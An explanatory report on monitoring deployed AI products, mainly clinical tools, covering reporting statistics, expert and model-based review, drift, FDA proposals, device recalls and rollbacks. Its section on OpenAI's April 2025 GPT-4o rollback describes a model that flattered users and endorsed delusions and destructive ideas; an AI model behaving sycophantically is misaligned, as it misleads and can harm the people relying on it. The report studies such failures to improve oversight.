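Grouping reports into broader categories can reveal some problems but hide others. For tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, Fusaroli and colleagues found nothing unusual under the single term "respiratory tract infection" (3 reports against an expected 2), but they found an excess when they included related terms such as pneumonia (109 against 83). For efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, a broad category of nerve damage showed no clear excess, although one specific kind within it did (10 against 2). A category as broad as "hallucination" could similarly hide a dangerous kind of error.

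The hardest problem is that many products run on the same foundation model. Disproportionality analysis assumes that the comparison reports cover a range of products, most of them unaffected by the error. Suppose the fault lies in the model, and tools built on it account for 900 of the other 1,200 reports. If wrong doses make up 20% of those 900 reports and 5% of the remaining 300, the comparison group has 195 wrong-dose reports, or about 16%. The clinical tool's PRR falls to 1.2, even though the fault now affects far more patients.

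Grouping the reports by foundation model would reveal the fault. Of the 1,100 reports about tools built on the faulty model, 220 would describe wrong doses, compared with 15 of the 300 about other tools, which brings the PRR back to 4. This requires a record of which model each product used at the time, and vendors don't always disclose it. If every tool ran on the same model, the analyst would have no comparison group.

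### Usage logs as denominators

Vendors usually hold the usage logs, which would let an analyst calculate rates instead of comparing complaints. A model's developer may see requests from many vendors' products. This would help with finding faults in a shared model, but the developer may not know which requests concerned doses. A hospital knows only about its own use. For public chatbots, the developer usually holds the whole log. Gailmard and colleagues note that AI companies use trade secrecy to keep information from regulators, so usage data may not become available unless a law or contract requires it. Vendors could provide monthly totals by version and type of task without revealing what any doctor typed.

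Breaking answers down by task makes the comparison fairer, because a tool can get a dose wrong only when it is asked about one. In the earlier comparison, the clinical tool had 10 reported wrong doses per million answers and the others had 30. But suppose only 100,000 of its 4 million answers concerned doses, compared with 600,000 of the others' 2 million. The clinical tool would then have 4 reported wrong doses per 10,000 dosing answers and the others would have 1, so its rate would be four times theirs instead of a third.

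Even with the right denominator, the result is a rate of reported errors, so the comparison is fair only if users of each tool are about equally likely to notice and report a wrong dose.

### Estimating how many events both lists missed

Analysts can sometimes estimate the number of unreported events by comparing two lists. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Ecologists catch and mark some of the fish in a lake, release them and count how many of the next catch have marks.

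Suppose one list contains 120 AI errors and another contains 80, with 24 errors on both. The first list therefore includes 24 of the second list's 80 errors, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all errors, the total is

$$N = \frac{120 \times 80}{24} = 400$$

The two lists together contain 176 different errors, so about 224 are on neither. Because only 24 errors are on both lists, the total could be anywhere from roughly 280 to 500, even if the method's assumptions hold.

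The main assumption is that appearing on one list does not make an error more or less likely to appear on the other. Public incident databases that draw on the same news stories violate it. Suppose there were 1,000 errors, the press covered 200 of them, and two databases independently picked 120 and 80 of those 200. The databases would share about 48 errors, and the formula would give a total of 120 × 80 / 48 = 200, which leaves out the 800 errors the press did not cover.

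Reports from a hospital's staff and complaints from its patients would make a better pair, since the two groups notice errors in different ways. But serious errors are more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if staff who report an error apologise to the patient, who then doesn't complain. The analyst must also recognise when two entries describe the same event. If she missed half of the 24 matches, the estimate would double to 800.

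### Testing for harm to particular groups

A fault may harm some groups more than others, as when the invented credit-scoring system refused loans to women on maternity leave. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a way to find these groups from reports about a single system as they arrive. The method compares the system's users with one another, so it still works if every rival product has the same fault.

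For each group $G$, the analyst needs to know its share of all users, $\mu_G^0$, and tests whether its share of reports, $\mu_G$, is more than $\beta$ times as large:

$$\mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

For example, if women on maternity leave make up 2% of loan applicants but 6% of complainants, their share of complainants is three times their share of applicants.

To catch harm early, the analyst should check for a pattern after every report. An ordinary significance test isn't suited to this, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the total chance of wrongly flagging a group however often the analyst checks, and set that limit at 10%.

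One of their tests works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with $1 for each group and bets against the claim that the group's share of reports is no more than $\beta\mu_G^0$. Each new report multiplies her money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(x - \beta\mu_G^0)$$

where $x$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. Suppose the group makes up 10% of users, $\beta$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A report from the group multiplies her money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so she can get rich only by luck. If it sends 40%, her money will typically grow to $290 after about 80 reports. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, $290 is the point at which the test flags a group (29 divided by 0.1). The real test adjusts the size of the bet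 as reports come in.

A group's larger share of reports could mean more harm or just more reporting. If the group sends at most $b$ times as many reports per harmful event as the average user, its risk of harm is at least $\beta/b$ times the average. For example, if the test flags a group at $\beta$ = 1.75 and $b$ is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But reports alone can't reveal $b$. If the two hospitals with the same error rate used the scribe equally often, the more honest one, which was ten times as likely to report an error, would send 91% of the reports. Its share of reports would be 1.8 times its share of use, with no difference in harm.

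The basic method also assumes that reports arrive independently and that the mix of people who send them stays the same. A lawsuit that produced hundreds of matching reports would violate this assumption, and an update that changed whom the model harmed could too. Dai and colleagues say analysts can relax the assumption.

The researchers first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, the US vaccine database, and compared 29 age and sex groups with government data on who had been vaccinated. With $\beta$ set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later research confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for,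 whereas in 2021 doctors' case studies would have had to suggest it first.

Their second trial used US mortgage applications from 2019, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They wanted to find groups whose members often failed to get a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected complaints, so they simulated them from about 183,000 refusals under several assumptions about who would report. With $\beta$ at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag its first group, whose true risk averaged about 1.7 times the overall rate. With $\beta$ at 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports.

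A faster test was less reliable. In a simulation where people in poor financial health were the most likely to complain, this test, with $\beta$ at 1.6, flagged a group after an average of 271 reports. The flagged groups' true risk averaged only 1.05 times the overall rate, so the test had mostly found people who complained more.

The simulated applicants were also unusually willing to report. In one version, 90% of those refused despite healthy finances reported it, whereas the median study of drug reactions found that 6% were reported. If reporting fell by the same proportion in every group, each group's share of the reports would stay the same, but the analyst would wait much longer for enough reports.

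A lender knows its applicants' ages and often their sex, so it could supply the shares the method needs. The developer of a public chatbot may know neither. The method also can't detect a fault that harms everyone equally, because no group's share of the reports would rise.

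## Testing and sampling models while they are in use

Errors that nobody notices go unreported. Active surveillance means looking for errors directly. A vendor or deployer can rerun a fixed test, have experts or a second model review real outputs, or watch for unexplained changes in the product's behaviour. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale in such methods, which is a good reason to use more than one.

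### Repeating a fixed test

A fixed test needs a set of cases with known answers. The vendor of an AI scribe might keep 500 recorded consultations, each with a checked list of the facts that belong in the note. The vendor would run the recordings through the product every week and after every change, and count the notes with a serious error.

Repeating the same test is most useful for showing that a product has changed, especially when a firm rents its model. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* (2026) warns that a supplier can update a model or its safety controls while the company using it sees only the downstream effect. A bank that asks its chatbot the same 500 questions about fees every night might detect such a change by the next morning.

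But the score also changes by chance, because the product can write a different note from the same recording. Suppose the number of faulty notes rises from 20 to 30. The vendor can look only at the recordings whose result changed. If 15 notes became faulty and 5 became correct, something has probably changed in the product, since chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time. If 28 became faulty and 18 became correct, the total is still 30, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 18% of the time.

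A fixed test misses whatever its designers left out. Recordings from 2025 won't cover a drug approved in 2026, and when a guideline changes, the test will mark the new, correct advice as wrong until someone updates the answer key. If the cases are public, they may also have been in the model's training data, and the model may do better on them than on real patients.

### Expert review of a random sample

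Experts can instead check a random sample of real outputs against the relevant records or documents. A clinician would compare a note with the recording, and a bank employee would compare a chatbot's answer with the contract. A lawyer would open each case that a research tool cited and see whether it supports the claim. Reviewers should apply criteria set in advance and be independent of both the vendor and the professional who used the output.

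This finds errors that nobody reported, and a random sample also gives an error rate. It is much less useful for rare errors, as the formula for tests before release, $1-(1-p)^n$, shows:

| Serious errors | Chance that 500 outputs include at least one | Error-free outputs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 63% | about 1,500 |
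| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about 30,000 |

The numbers in the right-hand column are roughly three divided by the error rate. A hospital that checks fifty notes a month would take ten years to check 6,000, and the scribe would have changed many times by then. At ten minutes a note, checking them would take 1,000 hours. If the sample contained one serious error, the hospital would need about 9,500 notes to reach the same conclusion. The table assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, they need twice as many notes.

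Reviewing fifty notes a month is still worthwhile for finding common errors. In 2024, physicians at UC Davis found that 5.3% of drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm. At that rate, a sample of fifty drafts would have a 93% chance of including at least one such error.

Reviewers can also sample the records where an error is most likely. Suppose an AI scribe omits an allergy from one note in 2,000, and one patient in ten has an allergy. The rate among those patients is one in 200, so reviewers would need to read about 600 of their notes, rather than 6,000 notes from all patients, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. But reviewers who read only these notes would never see an allergy that the scribe had invented for a patient with none. Some omissions take a lot of work to find in any sample. For example, a lawyer would have to repeat the research to discover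 a precedent that a research tool left out.

The most detailed published results come from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model built into the medical record advised clinicians. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found hallucinations in 3.4% of them, most often wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, or 7.8%. Clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of encounters, yet 67 of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The tool also helped in 118 encounters, where the final notes fully resolved a risk present in the clinician's first version.

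The criteria made a large difference. The model's guidance disagreed with local guidelines in only 14 records, so a check against the guidelines alone would have missed at least 101 of the 115 records with a harmful recommendation. Even this one-off review had only about a 52% chance of including an error that occurs once in 2,000 records.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, used a control group to show how clinicians would have done without the model, which reviewing the model's output can't show. Experts reviewed 2,000 encounters, and clinicians with the model had 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. For the most serious alerts, the experts judged the model's advice, whether the clinician followed it and whether that decision was justified. Hospitals could make the same three judgements in routine reviews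 to separate the model's mistakes from the clinician's.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes how a Dutch academic hospital reviewed these summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. The scores bunched near the top of the rating scale, which may have hidden small differences in quality. The researchers also couldn't compare their cases with all the hospital's discharges, so some departments may have been over-represented.

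There are few, if any, comparable results from law firms and banks. Their files are confidential, and a firm might worry that opposing lawyers or unhappy customers would use a published error rate against it.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read every output, which would be impractical for a team of experts. It needs the output, the source material and instructions on what counts as an error, and it returns a score or a list of suspected errors for people to check.

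Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in 50 of 100,000 notes, and a second model that reviews the notes catches 80% of these errors but also flags 2% of the good notes. It will flag about 2,040 notes, 40 of which contain a serious error. Clinicians who read the flagged notes will find an error in about one of every 51, compared with one in 2,000 if they picked notes at random.

The ten missed errors are harder to deal with because they lie among some 98,000 unflagged notes. Clinicians would have to read about 25,000 of these notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A hospital can more easily measure how often its reviewing model misses errors by planting known ones in copies of good notes. When Fox and colleagues did this, their AI reviewers did little better than chance at noticing omissions, so the 80% in this example would be far too optimistic for a missing allergy.

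Somebody has to check a reviewing model's flags before they can be counted as an error rate. In *CuraView* (2026), a model reviewed discharge summaries that Meditron-7B, a small medical language model, had written for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%), mostly for invented facts. No physician had checked the flags, so the researchers called the figure a screening estimate.

Models can copy experts' judgements fairly well on some tasks. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, language models closely reproduced clinicians' quality ratings after training on a relatively small set of examples. Their ratings matched less well for the section about medication changes, where a mistake can easily hurt a patient. The researchers suspect that the more than twenty clinicians who supplied the ratings judged this section less consistently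 than others.

### Watching for drift

Drift monitoring compares statistics about a product's inputs and outputs over time and raises an alarm when one crosses a threshold. It works without knowing the right answer in any single case. A hospital could track patients' ages, the length of notes, how much doctors edit the drafts and what share of notes list a drug allergy.

For example, if 1,200 of 10,000 notes list an allergy one month and 1,050 of 10,000 do the next, the fall is too large to attribute to chance. An update may have made the scribe omit allergies, or the hospital may have opened a clinic for younger patients. Someone has to read some of the notes to find out. Similarly, if doctors edit the drafts less, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them carefully.

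A fault that has been present from the start causes no drift. If the scribe has omitted an allergy from one note in 2,000 since the hospital bought it, the fault won't change the share of notes that list an allergy. Even if the fault appeared overnight, the monthly count of notes listing an allergy would fall only from 1,200 to about 1,195, and no threshold could separate that from ordinary variation.

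Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, suggest also tracking each query's cost and response time, since a sudden change may mean the model is behaving differently. A deployer can do this even when the vendor discloses nothing about its updates.

### Monitoring capabilities instead of tasks

Kellogg and colleagues think that hospitals have wrongly applied assumptions about older kinds of AI to language models. A model that predicts sepsis learns one task from a defined group of patients. Its performance will decline as patients come to differ from that group, so it makes sense to monitor each such model for decline. A language model did not learn the hospital's task from a defined group of patients, so the hospital can't assume that its performance will inevitably decline in the same way. Its performance may still vary with the group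 of patients, the wording of prompts, new medical knowledge and the software around the model.

A hospital may use language models for hundreds of tasks. Monitoring each one separately would be impractical and could miss a fault shared by several tasks. Kellogg and colleagues therefore propose grouping tasks that rely on the same model and capability, such as summarising, translating, extracting data or answering clinical questions.

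In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' stays, draft consultation notes and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in all three tasks, but too rarely in any one of them for anyone to see a pattern. Together, the cases show that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so the hospital adds a step that shortens inputs for every task.

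Some invented numbers show why pooling helps. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs a month for each task and normally find ten with missing information:

| Task | Usual number | This month | Chance of at least this many if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of hospital stays | 10 | 15 | 8% |
| Consultation notes | 10 | 15 | 8% |
| Discharge instructions | 10 | 15 | 8% |
| All three | 30 | 45 | 0.6% |

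No single task's count would trigger an alarm, but the total would. Pooling can also hide a problem when only one task has got worse. A month with 15, 10 and 10 cases gives a total of 35, and chance would produce at least that many about 20% of the time. A hospital should therefore monitor its tasks both together and separately.

No hospital could check everything by hand, so Kellogg and colleagues recommend frequent automated screening, done partly by models that act as reviewers. People would examine the flagged cases and would also have to check the reviewing models from time to time. The riskiest uses, such as recommending treatment without a human check, would still have their own monitoring.

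Kellogg and colleagues have so far argued for their proposal without reporting results. They acknowledge that their list of capabilities is incomplete, that many of the measures still need human review, and that nobody has settled how often to test or when to raise an alarm. Staff may also write prompts for their own use without telling the hospital. Grouping by model is harder still when a hospital buys from several vendors, because a vendor may not disclose which model its product runs on. Two tasks that both involve summarising may fail for different reasons. Kellogg and colleagues suggest keeping example inputs for every task, so that staff can test whether a fault is shared and whether one fix works for every task affected.

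### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA is considering several of these methods for medical devices that use generative AI. It described them in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and asked the public 26 questions. According to the agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's paper covers only products that legally count as medical devices, so it would not apply to most AI scribes.

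**Two axes of risk.** The FDA suggests judging a product's risk by what it does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. What it does ranges from giving information, through information that directs someone to act, to taking action under a professional's supervision and finally taking action alone. The harm ranges from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) give some of the FDA's examples:

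| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care; how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA treats the difference between informing and directing users as a matter of degree. A chat can begin with general information and drift into instructions, and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the advice less directive. The risk may be higher if the user is a patient or a generalist, who is less able than a specialist to spot a mistake. Sending too many people to emergency care counts as a harm, as does sending too few. Under this scheme, the assistant that recommended daily methotrexate would rank high for harm even though it only gave advice. But Covington points out that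 the FDA's paper doesn't specify which products are devices, or how much testing or monitoring each level of risk would require.

**Monitoring options.** Before release, a manufacturer would test the finished product, and not just the foundation model inside it, on a set of standard tasks. It would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for example by running the product on live cases without letting its output affect care. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that these results could become the baseline for judging the product later. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the FDA describes three ways to monitor it after release:

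- repeating the tests on a schedule, and after events such as a change of model, against thresholds set in advance
- having qualified, independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs against set criteria
- checking for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model's components

The FDA also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate those agents. Innolitics reports that an AI model used to judge test results would have to be as independent as a human expert, which could rule out a model from the same developer as the product's model. The FDA has not decided who should do which part of the monitoring, and provider groups want the product's makers to bear most of the responsibility.

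The most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The argument for this is that no test before release can cover open-ended inputs, varying outputs and later changes to the model, but patients would bear the risk until monitoring finds any problems.

If a manufacturer tests 1,500 cases before release and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below one in 500. Testing 6,000 cases with the same result would lower that limit to one in 2,000. If the true rate is close to one in 500 and doctors use the product 100,000 times a month, it will make about 200 serious errors a month. Clinicians who review 500 random outputs a month will need three months for a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then the product will have made about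 600. Reviewing 500 a day would cut this to three days and about 20 errors, but at ten minutes per output, it would take about 2,500 hours a month. Testing less before release and relying on review afterwards therefore makes more sense for products whose errors do little harm, or whose manufacturers can pay for a great deal of review.

The FDA may not go through with the ideas for post-release controls. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed post-release data to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that these controls may require new legal powers.

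**Updates to foundation models.** A product can change because its manufacturer updates it or because another company updates the model it runs on. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to a third party's model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require the developer to give notice of changes, and a technical control could keep the product on a fixed version. After an update, the manufacturer could repeat its pre-release tests and compare the scores. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering controls on changes that range from a record in the manufacturer's own files to prior authorisation by the agency, and that include advance approval of some planned changes.

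The FDA is considering voluntary, confidential files in which developers could describe a model's known failures, its results for different groups of patients and their commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the file without seeing its contents. This would help the FDA's reviewers more than it would help a manufacturer trying to work out why its product had started making mistakes. Developers may also choose not to take part. According to Innolitics, the FDA asks what would make the files useful given developers' "limited incentive to disclose".

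## Correcting, suspending and withdrawing a model

Once tests or reports have confirmed a fault, somebody has to decide how much of the product to change or switch off. Take the assistant that recommended daily methotrexate in 6 of 50 reruns. Its vendor has several options, most of which have a rough counterpart for drugs and devices:

| Action on the assistant | Drug counterpart | Device counterpart |
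|---|---|---|
| Warn users to check doses | New warning on the label, letter to doctors | Safety notice to users |
| Stop answering questions about doses | Restriction to certain patients or prescribers | Narrower approved use |
| Change the prompt, add a filter or correct a source document | Change to the formula (rare) | Software correction |
| Return to an earlier version | None; replacing a faulty batch is closest | Reinstalling earlier software |
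| Suspend the whole product | Halt to sales during an investigation | Instruction to stop using the device |
| Withdraw it for good | Withdrawal, as with thalidomide | Removal from the market |

A warning is the quickest measure but probably the weakest. In the messaging simulation, physicians missed many faulty drafts even though their task was to review them.

A new prompt can take effect within hours but may fix only the reported error. If the vendor adds an instruction that patients with arthritis take methotrexate weekly, the assistant may still tell patients to take the weekly dose of another drug every day. A filter that blocks any answer containing both "methotrexate" and "daily" would also block a correct warning never to take it daily. If the assistant copied a typo from the clinic's guideline, the clinic needs to correct the guideline.

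A vendor that runs software on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas a drug company that recalls tablets has to reach pharmacies and people's homes. However, a bad fix also reaches every customer at once. Fixing an AI scribe that left out allergies does not restore them to notes that doctors have already signed, so the hospital also has to find and correct those notes.

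### Recalls of AI devices

A medical device recall can range from a quick software update to removal from the market, according to the trade news site Healthcare Brew. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. There were fewer separate faults than recalls, because a single recall that covered three devices was counted three times.

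About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route, known as 510(k). A manufacturer using this route must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without new clinical data. At the end of the study, 108 recalls (59%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. The manufacturer may fix a product before the FDA closes the recall, so an open recall doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals are still using a faulty product.

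Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But public companies accounted for nearly 99% of the recalled units, so their products may be more widely used, which gives people more chances to find a fault.

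The later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days of authorisation. The raw figures again link recalls to missing evidence:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
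| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The link between missing information and recalls is much less certain after adjusting for other differences between the devices. Devices with missing information then have a 39% higher recall rate, but the plausible range runs from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. The researchers still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher. Product type had a clearer effect. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices.

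Even a reported study may be weak evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier analysis of the same 903 devices, found details of the study design for only four of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study. The two recall studies cover many of the same products, so they don't independently confirm each other. Together they give a reason to worry about devices that reach the market untested, but they don't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

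These studies of device recalls offer little evidence about language models. Their data end before the FDA cleared UpDoc, and most AI scribes do not count as medical devices. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls. If a vendor reworded a prompt after twenty complaints, the change would probably not appear in such data.

In the cohort study, the most commonly recorded problems for recalled devices concerned how people used them (12 of the 43), slightly ahead of faults in the software's operation (11). Retraining a model may not help when people use it for the wrong task, but clearer instructions or a narrower permitted use might.

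### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from careless updates but can also delay a fix. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain updates in advance, when it authorises the device, and the manufacturer can later make them without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

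1. a description of each specific change the manufacturer intends to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set beforehand
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

The FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps this structure. The agency's invented examples show how narrow the permission is:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
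|---|---|---|
| Software that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use with two more phones whose cameras meet the minimum standard | Use with a thermal camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

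If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the result and not release the change. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version, and how they will track harm separately for each update. It asks whether they will rerun past patients' data on the new version and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters. For an AI scribe, the equivalent would be to rerun stored recordings after a fix and look for allergies that the old version left out.

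*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, in patients whose data had not been used to train it. The researchers also checked that it was no worse for particular groups of patients.

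This works well for a product that answers one question, but an assistant that answers thousands of different questions needs many more pass marks, and some will be missing. A plan could probably cover routine updates to the assistant's drug guidelines, with a set of dosing questions as the test. Replacing the foundation model is harder to plan for, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan doesn't permit unrestricted model replacement. Lenz thinks these plans could help with generative AI but points out that its performance may drift even when nobody has made a distinct change.

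### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
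| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude from early use and user feedback that the behaviour is unacceptable, and change the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The first fix came about two days after the full release, and the complete fix came about four days after the release. Users had noticed the fault quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was endorsing even delusions and destructive ideas.

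OpenAI's tests before release had missed the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It later suspected that several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. The FDA asks manufacturers to assess planned changes together as well as individually, which is meant to catch this kind of problem.

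Four days is fast, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Anyone could recognise the flattery in a single conversation, and one company controlled the model, the product and the servers. If the update had instead made the model omit an allergy from one in every 2,000 notes, the weekend's feedback would hardly have changed, and doctors might have given the faulty notes a thumbs-up.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle. Lawyers and doctors who used ChatGPT that weekend had little warning that its behaviour might have changed. The company promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems such as hallucination as reasons to block a release.

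### When the developer changes a hospital's model

Correcting a model is harder when three organisations are involved in the product. Suppose a vendor supplies a hospital with an assistant that runs on a model rented from a developer. On 2 March the developer releases an update that confuses weekly and daily doses more often than the previous version did. The developer sends a quarter of requests to the new version for the first week and all of them after that. On 20 March a hospital pharmacist stops a prescription for daily methotrexate, which should have been weekly.

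At this point the developer doesn't know about the prescription, the hospital doesn't know about the update, and the vendor may not know about either. Developers often offer both a dated version of a model, which stays the same until they retire it, and a general name that always leads to the latest version. A vendor that uses the general name can receive an update without doing anything. Unless its contract requires notice or its own tests detect the change, it may first hear of the problem from the pharmacist.

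The hospital then has to find out which other patients received a wrong dose. Suppose its doctors ask the assistant 20,000 dosing questions a year. They asked 1,000 of these between 2 and 20 March, including 400 in the first week. Checking an answer against the patient's record takes five minutes.

| What the hospital knows | Answers to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the assistant made an error | A year's worth, 20,000 | 1,667 hours |
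| The date of the update | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| The version behind each answer | About 700 | 58 hours |

The date alone is not enough to identify which version gave an answer, because both versions were in use during the first week. OpenAI's GPT-4o update also took two days to reach everyone.

Nobody holds all the necessary records. The developer can tell which version of the model handled a request, the vendor has the prompt and the retrieved documents, and the hospital knows the patient and the prescription. To combine these records, all three must keep the same reference number for each answer. The vendor's records matter because the model is not the only thing that can change. Crowell & Moring also list prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and user interfaces. If the vendor had caused the fault by rewording its prompt on 2 March, the model's version number would not have changed.

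Version records also let investigators rerun the query behind a faulty answer under the original conditions and compare error rates before and after an update. Even with good records, the vendor can return to an earlier version only if the developer still offers it. Device law partly requires version records. If a device must carry a unique identifier, each new version needs a new identifier, and the FDA asks manufacturers how users will see the version when they review an output. These rules don't cover AI scribes that are not devices.

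While the search goes on, somebody has to decide whether doctors should keep using the assistant. "Who has the authority?" asked Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, the patient safety nonprofit, in November 2026. Health Data Management splits his question into three decisions: overriding the tool at once, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back. In this case, the options depend on who acts:

- A doctor can ignore an answer, which protects only her own patient.
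- The hospital can switch the assistant off for all its staff.
- The vendor can block dosing questions or return to the earlier model for every hospital it serves.
- The developer can restore the earlier model for every vendor.
- The FDA can step in under its device powers only if the assistant is legally a device.

The hospital can act fastest, but only if it has already authorized someone to suspend answers. The pharmacist on duty should be able to suspend dosing answers without waiting for a committee, since a false alarm only means a few hours of looking up doses by hand. Switching off the entire assistant is more disruptive because staff also lose its help with other tasks. The tool in the Kenyan clinics, for example, helped about as often as it gave harmful advice. If the fault is confined to doses, suspending only the dosing answers keeps most of the benefit.

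Deciding whether to correct, suspend or withdraw a model is easier when the rules are set beforehand. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends releasing updates in stages, with stopping or rollback rules fixed in advance. For example, a vendor might automatically restore the earlier version if the model recommended two dangerous doses in a nightly test. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that once the postponed high-risk rules apply, a company will have to suspend, restrict or otherwise correct a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

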